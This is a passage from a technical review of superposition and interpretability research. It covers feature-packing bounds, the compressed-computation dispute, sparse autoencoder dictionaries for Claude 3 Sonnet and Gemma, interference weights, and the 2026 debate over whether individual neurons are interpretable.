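which is 99% at $p = 0.01$.

A linear decoder can only multiply $h$ by a number and add a constant. Its best estimate of the first feature is $p + h/2$. At $p = 0.01$, this gives 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, although the correct values are 1 and 0. Half of the variance remains unexplained however sparse the features become. A linear probe, which is a linear decoder trained to detect one property, could therefore score poorly on a feature that a non-linear decoder recovers almost perfectly.

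A linear decoder can do better by reading a feature along a different direction from the one in which the network writes it. Suppose one feature adds $(1, 0)$ to the hidden vector and another adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. These directions overlap by 0.6, but reading along $(1, -0.75)$ gives exactly 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) stress in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a feature's reading direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions, though the writing directions may overlap a lot.

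### How wide a layer has to be

When features outnumber dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, but each overlap can be small. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$, counting each pair twice. For five directions in a plane this is 7.5, so the pentagon has the least total overlap possible. The largest single overlap, ignoring its sign, obeys the Welch bound:

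$$\max_{i\neq j} |W_i \cdot W_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is only 0.03. A plane is an unusually cramped place to store features.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once. If at most $k$ features are active, keeping every overlap below $\epsilon/k$ keeps the total error of a linear reading below $\epsilon$. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ has to grow with the square of $k$. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough, and that no cleverer choice of directions does much better, because any linear scheme needs a width of order at least

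$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

The number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. For a million features with at most 10 active, the random construction needs about 22,000 dimensions to keep errors below 0.5, which is enough to tell whether a feature is on or off. Allowing 20 active features raises this to about 88,000, while going from a million features to a trillion, still with at most 10 active, raises it only to about 44,000.

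Sparse optimisation, a method from compressed sensing, needs less width than a linear reading. For each hidden vector, it searches for the feature strengths that would produce that vector and have the smallest total. With suitable directions, a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ is enough for exact recovery, so doubling $k$ only about doubles the width. But the search takes many steps, while the next layer of a network can do a linear reading in one.

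Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear reading barely changes the width it needs. The ReLU was essential in the one-dimensional example, but that code fails whenever both features are active, and their bounds require success on every allowed input. Most inputs are easier than the worst one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for the toy model's own decoder and on/off features that are active at random, well-spread directions usually allow correct detection with $k$ as large as order $m/\log n$, compared with about $\sqrt{m}$ if every input has to work. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) reports a similar improvement for linear readings of typical inputs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that in trained toy models, the width at which the network represents every feature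 grows with the average number active at once, in line with the compressed-sensing bound.

### Storing features and computing with them

The toy model only has to return its input, but a working layer also has to compute new features, such as "a capital city in France" from "a capital city" and "in France". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features can take far more neurons than storing them. Representing $n$ sparse on/off features can take as few as order $\log n$ neurons, while computing $n$ features that each combine two inputs takes at least order $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit.

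The proof counts bits in the weights. Suppose one network design must be able to put a million features into any order, depending on its weights. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!)$, or about 18.5 million bits, to specify one of them. A layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, which hold only 8 million bits at 8 bits each. That is too few, however the activation vectors pack the features. In general, $N$ neurons per layer give about $N^2$ weights, so the number of features the network can compute is at most of order $N^2/\log N$.

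Shi and colleagues caution that this bound applies to a design that must handle every task in a large family. A single regular task can need much less, just as the rule for modular addition can be shorter than the table. For example, Kaarel Hänni and colleagues designed a layer that detects every pair of active features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both features in a pair indicates whether both are active. Other active features sometimes make the same neurons fire, but with sparse inputs the average stays close to the right answer. The guarantee holds only for extremely large networks and does not cover whether training would find such a solution.

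### The dispute over compressed computation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Dan Braun and colleagues, introduced a small network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so an obvious solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which suggested that its neurons were each helping to compute more than one ReLU.

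Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the setup. The network wrote its inputs into a residual stream along random directions that overlapped slightly, which mixed a little of each input into the others' outputs. The neurons were in effect learning the target

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

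where the matrix $M$ contains the unintended mixing. With $M$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network that had trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as it trained further on clean targets.

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the mixing and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again learned only half of the 100 functions, but with the fourth power of the error it learned all of them about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5 under squared error, but four times as much under the fourth power, so spreading the error over all the outputs reduces the total. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had this effect.

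In the resulting network, each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values onto another input's set of neurons, the second input's output became the strongest in every pair they tested. This result is much better evidence than a low loss because the experiment tests the proposed mechanism directly. The outputs are somewhat too small, which limits the interference that reaches inactive outputs.

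Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers, and the later two largely settle what these networks do. The original network did not show computation in superposition, but the version trained with the new loss very probably does. Squared error was enough to produce superposition when a network only had to store features, but not when it had to compute with them. Language models train on code length, which is neither of these losses, so the result does not establish how much they compute in superposition.

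### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

Superposition could explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. Some researchers doubt that real neurons mix unrelated concepts as often as this suggests. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance, even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

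Before training, the weights are random, so each feature lines up slightly better with one neuron than with the others. Training strengthens that link. If the total activation is also penalized, the feature's weaker links disappear and it ends up on a single neuron. If two features start out closest to the same neuron and push it in the same direction, they interfere, and one of them is displaced from that neuron. If they push it in opposite directions, ReLU removes the interference, and both can remain on it.

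With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features. Each pair lands on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and about half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$. For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with toy networks agreed well with the formula, but only one feature was ever active at a time, so sharing a neuron caused no interference. Features that often occur together would interfere, which would push training toward separating them.

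The two explanations can both be true, but they lead to different predictions about wider layers. Superposition is unnecessary once a layer has one dimension per feature, whereas accidental sharing only becomes less common in proportion to the layer's width. Looking at a single neuron doesn't reveal which cause is responsible, because two features that share it by accident can look exactly like an opposite pair in the toy model.

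A neuron can be polysemantic even when no feature directions overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two perpendicular features in a plane, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but a linear decoder can separate them perfectly. To show that a layer is in superposition, researchers have to find more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. In the toy model the features are known from the start, but in a language model researchers first have to estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders.

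## Reading overlapping features out of language models

Researchers estimate a language model's features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activation vectors. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors at one place. Templeton and colleagues recorded the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. For each vector $x$, the autoencoder computes a long list of strengths:

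$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a reading direction and $c_i$ is a constant. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up a second set of directions, $d_i$, in proportion to these strengths:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The list of directions is the dictionary, and it has far more entries than $x$ has dimensions. Training adjusts the directions and constants to minimise

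$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours solutions in which only a few dictionary entries are active at once. Without it, a dictionary this large could rebuild the vectors in endless ways. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

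The penalty also distorts the strengths. If a vector consists of a single direction of length 1 at strength $s$, the loss is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore underestimates the strength by $\lambda/2$ and misses anything weaker than that. Templeton and colleagues believe this shrinkage significantly harms their results.

Templeton and colleagues call the dictionary's entries features, but an entry may not match a feature of the network. The method assumes that activation vectors are sparse sums of directions. It does not test this assumption, since a researcher can train a dictionary of any size on any vectors.

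### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries. Many entries in the larger ones were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live entries | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

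On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors.

Many of the entries have a clear meaning. One in the largest dictionary is most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another entry responds to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English.

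Templeton and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by fixing an entry's strength at an artificial value while the model ran. When they set the bridge entry to ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the code-error entry to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set the same entry to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected program. When they raised an entry for addition functions to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 for a program that multiplied 1 by 2.

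The researchers had interpreted these entries only from the texts that activated them, so the effects on output are independent evidence for the interpretations. However, strengths of three to ten times the maximum are far outside the model's normal range. In a gentler test, the researchers removed entries that were active at their natural strength. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the model has to complete "John feels". The two entries that most favoured "sad" over "happy" represented sadness and wanting to be alone.

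The dictionaries are also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own entries. The pattern Templeton and colleagues found suggests that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live entries.

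Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but even large models have only tens of thousands of dimensions. If a tenth of the million live entries in the smallest dictionary each matched a different feature, the model would very probably have more features than dimensions. The argument for superposition therefore depends on how well entries match features.

### Entries that split, absorb one another or change

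The San Francisco entries show feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general entry with several more specific ones. The specific entries may be meaningful, but there is no obvious size at which the splitting should stop, so we cannot infer how many features the model has from the number of entries.

Feature absorption is more misleading, because it leaves a gap in an entry that appears to work. Suppose a model represents "San Francisco" along $(1, 0)$ and "Alcatraz" along $(0, 1)$, and every text about Alcatraz is also about San Francisco. A text about Alcatraz therefore produces the vector $(1, 1)$. A dictionary with one entry for each feature needs a strength of 1 for both, for a total of 2. An alternative dictionary has an Alcatraz entry along $(1, 1)$ and a San Francisco entry that is inactive whenever the text is about Alcatraz. This reconstructs the vector equally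 well with a total strength of 1.41, so the penalty favours it. Someone who monitors the San Francisco entry would then miss every text about Alcatraz.

Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of more than 200 dictionaries. Absorption got worse as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 entries, even though reconstruction and interpretability scores improved. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones.

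Chance also affects which features a dictionary contains. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. This could happen partly because a model has far more features than a dictionary has entries, so each run finds a different selection. It could also mean that many different dictionaries fit the activation vectors about equally well, in which case there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the model's own list of features.

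### Dictionaries held near random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores distinguish a correct dictionary from an incorrect one. In one experiment, they made vectors from known directions, combining about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these vectors, each with as many dictionary entries as there were directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore explain about as much variance as the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries did while missing most of the true directions.

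This test was hard because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add an error of around 0.45 to a linear reading of any other feature. Real residual streams are much wider, which reduces this overlap. But Korznikov and colleagues note that real features are correlated, and they expect this to make recovery harder.

Their second experiment used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 entries and compared them with restricted versions. In the main one, each dictionary direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The headline scores were close:

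| Test | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting an entry's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training still had plenty of room to align the restricted directions with real features, so they were less random than the restriction suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

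Completely fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison, although the reading directions were still trained. The fixed directions did worse on two of the tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on changing facts. But they matched ordinary training on detecting a concept from one entry at one of the sparsity settings, where both scored 0.70. Among tens of thousands of entries, some will track a given concept by chance, so this test doesn't reliably show whether a dictionary has learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

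Tests with a known answer separate learned structure from chance more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. Reconstructing the board from dictionary entries scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for the same method on a transformer with random weights. Linear probes trained on each property of the board reached 0.98, so the dictionary missed some information that the model had. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues used dictionary entries to control which of two names GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, would predict at the end of a sentence. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

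Claims about individual dictionary entries are the best supported. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge is active in text about the bridge, and adjusting it changes the output as expected. Both remain true even if another training run would have produced a different dictionary. It is much harder to defend the claim that a dictionary lists the model's own units, or that its size matches the number of those units. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers trained on activation vectors did better on average than dictionaries at finding concepts that a researcher can name in advance.

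### Counting features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to get a less arbitrary count from a dictionary. They add up each entry's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries, which gives a set of shares $p_i$. The effective number of features is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the shares, calculated with natural logarithms. Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then $F$ is only 3.4, because rare and weak entries count for less. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons in the layer gives the degree of superposition, with values above 1 meaning that features have to share dimensions.

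In 100 toy models, Bereska and colleagues found that the number of effective features counted with a sparse autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with the number calculated from the models' own weights. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count peaked in an early MLP layer. They report both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for this layer, and the larger figure is 20 times the layer's width. Small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence never had more than one effective feature per dimension, and their performance collapsed when they were compressed further. This fits the toy-model result that superposition needs sparse features, because sorting a sequence uses much the same features on every input.

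Problems with the dictionary also affect the count $F$. If every entry split into two equally active halves, $F$ would double even though the network had not changed. Bereska and colleagues found that the count kept growing with the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was weak, but leveled off when it was stronger. They recommend using the count to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute number.

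They used this count of effective features to test a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an input that make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues had argued that interference lets an attacker disturb one feature by changing others. If so, training a network to resist attacks should reduce its number of effective features. In image classifiers, the result depended on the task and the size of the network. The number rose by up to 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them.

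These results count against the prediction that resistance to attacks always comes with fewer features. They are weaker evidence about interference, because a wide layer may be able to add features without making them overlap.

### Overlap and the benefit of width

A language model's output directions, one for each token in its vocabulary, can be studied without a dictionary. The model predicts the next token by comparing the final residual stream with each of these directions. A typical vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the stream has a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

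*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that overlap between features helps explain why larger models have lower loss. As in the toy models, random directions in $m$ dimensions have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, and no arrangement does much better when directions far outnumber dimensions. An active feature interferes with reading another in proportion to their overlap, so the squared error is proportional to $1/m$. Doubling the model's width $m$ should therefore halve this part of the loss.

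Without superposition, a network of width $m$ should represent only the $m$ most common features, so its loss should depend on how often the other features occur. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, doubling the width should reduce the loss by only about 13%. Liu and colleagues confirmed both predictions in a version of the toy model with adjustable superposition. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for several very different distributions of feature frequency. It fell faster only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

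They then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between output directions fell roughly as $1/m$. For the loss they fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text. The fit gave $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, imply $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

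The agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that overlap causes the trend. Random directions would also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$, so finding this value in trained models is weak evidence about how they arrange their features. Wider models are usually deeper too, and depth separately reduces loss. Liu and colleagues do not know by how much, and they suppose that depth's contribution falls at a similar rate. At least one other theory also predicts that loss falls as $1/m$, though mainly for models with more parameters than their task needs. An experiment that changed the overlap in language models of a fixed width and depth would be much stronger evidence.

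### Interference in the weights

Overlap should also leave traces in a model's weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these traces in a toy model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for them in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream.

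The simplest path through this model goes straight from the current token to the prediction. The dot product of the current token's starting vector and another token's output direction is the amount by which the first token raises the second's score as the next token. Turner and colleagues call these numbers virtual weights. This path has 4,096 × 4,096 (about 16.8 million) virtual weights, but they all come from 2.1 million parameters. Training therefore cannot set each one independently, and strengthening a useful connection also strengthens others that overlap with it.

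For example, the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" on this path favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. If training could set this weight separately, nothing in the data would make it large.

Turner and colleagues score every virtual weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ that acts directly on a token's score, this is

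$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token. A weight towards a token with a probability of 0.1 is about 900 times as effective as an equally large weight towards a token with a probability of 0.0001. This is how the model can tolerate the connection from "IN" to "utions". Other paths make "utions" so improbable that the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN".

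The other score, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss from removing the weight. It is negative for harmful weights, such as the one towards "utions". Helpfulness is a more direct test of whether a weight is useful, but it takes so much computation that Turner and colleagues measured it only for samples and selected examples.

To include the MLP layer, they replaced its neurons with 4,096 units that were easier to interpret, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. The whole model then had 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (0.015 bits) per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each group the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Size was a much poorer guide to whether a weight was helpful, since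 helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

This is unusually direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, because the path from token to token can be analyzed without estimating features. But the model was very small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

Removing interference still left a complicated model. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that the same computation would look simpler if described in other units, such as parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

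## Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes its transformer using units that replace neurons, because neurons are usually thought to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts. It also finds that weights between these units are generally easier to interpret than weights between neurons. Much of the field has also set neurons aside because of polysemanticity. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake and that most neurons make sense on their own. The dispute goes back to an image classifier from 2014.

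### A car among dog neurons

In the image classifier InceptionV1, one neuron in a late layer responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could interpret many neurons in the network's early layers but almost none in its last. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, describes another example, in which a neuron that detected cars seemed to pass its signal to a set of later neurons that detected dogs.

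They interpreted this as a way of storing the car. Suppose a car adds 0.5 to each of eight dog neurons, while a dog drives one of the eight to 1, depending on its breed, and leaves the rest at zero. A later neuron that sums all eight, subtracts 3 and applies ReLU outputs 1 for the car. For the dog, the result is 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. The network has stored the car in neurons that also represent dogs. Four different breeds of dog together would produce the same output as a car, but few photographs show four breeds at once. This is superposition in a layer of neurons, or packing for short.

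### Why a mixed neuron is weak evidence

The car circuit was important evidence because a neuron that responds to unrelated things proves little by itself. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from the observation that many neurons look mixed, which superposition is only one way to explain. Rotated features and accidental sharing can also make neurons look mixed.

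Sometimes the task itself calls for mixing. A network can multiply two numbers by using

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

A network can compute the product $xy$ as $((x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2)/4$. With $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, this gives $(25 - 1)/4 = 6$. Four ReLU neurons can roughly approximate the two squares. The layer has room for both features, $x$ and $y$, but a researcher who varies them one at a time will find neurons that respond to either, and may conclude that each neuron represents two features. One could equally say that $x + y$ and $x - y$ are the natural features here and that the researcher started with the wrong ones.

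*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* attributes a substantial share of mixed neurons to superposition, partly because some neurons in language models respond to things that almost certainly have no connection. Early attempts to interpret neurons were discouraging. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in image models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Ten years later, researchers at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity.

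### Nothing reads the hidden car

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the earlier reading of InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The main objection to the hidden car is that Cammarata found no later neuron that uses it. Packing is only useful to a network if something unpacks the result, like the neuron in the example that adds up all eight values. Cammarata had also never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

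According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Cammarata's team traced signals through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog neurons" instead respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera, whether it is a car or a dog. The signal from these neurons feeds both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. So later neurons do use the signal, but as information about the object's pose, and they don't recover "car" from the pattern as a whole.

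Cammarata blames the old tools for the confusion. Feature visualisation, the standard method, adjusts an artificial image until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 learned from far more pictures of dogs than cars, so these images tend to drift towards dogs. For the cat-and-car neuron, the team kept the artificial images closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and looked for what suppresses the neuron most. They now think the neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

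The missing reader is a good argument against packing in this circuit, but the new labels are easier to doubt. Anyone who looks long enough for a shape that foxes, flames and cars share will probably find one. A label such as "V shape" becomes convincing when it predicts the neuron's response to pictures that weren't used to choose it.

### A repaired network

Cammarata attributes the mixing of unrelated concepts in InceptionV1's late-layer neurons to faults in the network's architecture. Later designers changed image networks to help deep layers learn better, which also happened to make the neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata reports that in a network with such changes but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, it should have appeared in this network too.

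Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata did not find unrelated things combined in one neuron to save room at any size.

Many newer architectures let information bypass a layer, which could relieve a shortage of neurons in that layer. 高 reports an experiment by Cammarata that ruled this out by using the original InceptionV1, which has no such bypass. Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were easy to interpret. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Two others detected various kinds of circle.

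This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because ten dimensions are too few for packing in extra features to work well. Random directions in ten dimensions typically overlap by about 0.3, so three other active features would add an error of about 0.55 to a linear reading of any one feature. A patch of a photograph easily contains that many edges, colours and textures. Superposition therefore also predicts that such a layer will drop or merge most of its features. The results for the last layer are more informative, because any particular kind of object is absent from most pictures, and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues did pack in extra features when each one was usually absent.

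Those toy models, however, could not merge related features into coarser ones, because their features were mostly independent and the loss penalized errors in the strength of each one. Vans and taxis both have wheels and windows and appear on roads, so a single car neuron keeps most of the information about either that a later layer uses. A network could group its related features coarsely and still pack the unrelated ones together. The amount of packing to expect in a language model would then depend on how many of its features are closely related to others.

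### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to cases related to those it first detected, then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees the neuron only after training may think it detects two unrelated things.

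The same can happen with images. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers, simultaneously extends to other yellow things, round things, and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli.

Recursive generalization and packing should look different during training. A network that packs puts two concepts in one neuron because they rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked about as well. A neuron that generalizes adds cases close to those it already detects, so copies of the model saved during training should show the intermediate steps in order. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the neurons that were hardest to interpret, and saw them expand to neighbouring concepts. Without a record of these steps, recursive generalization could explain almost any pairing, since a short chain of associations can link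 almost any two things.

### Auditing the neurons of a language model

In many current language models a neuron can have a large negative output as well as a large positive one. The neuron has two reading directions, $g$ and $u$, and for a residual stream vector $h$ it outputs

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and close to zero when $z$ is very negative, so $g$ works as a gate. If $g \cdot h = 3$ and $u \cdot h = 2$, the output is 5.7. If $u \cdot h$ is −2 instead, the output is −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector to the stream. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles and judges them separately.

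In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand another 2–4%. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. A neuron may still have two jobs if each of its poles has a different one. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons.

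Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one concept and on how weak an activation the auditor still counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which one auditor might count as a separate concept and another might not. The tool also missed that some of this neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", because it only used earlier text. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons with strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata included an overall score mainly because early readers wanted one, and advises against relying on it too heavily.

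In November, a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer of such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token, the loss rose by 2.9%.

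They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons use its output, and grouped the activations that work in the same way into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping activations this way gives the researcher less freedom than asking whether two texts seem similar.

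Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested how well it predicted the neuron's behavior. A judge model given the description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the neuron's activations with these estimates undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by switching the neuron off. A model given only the description could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

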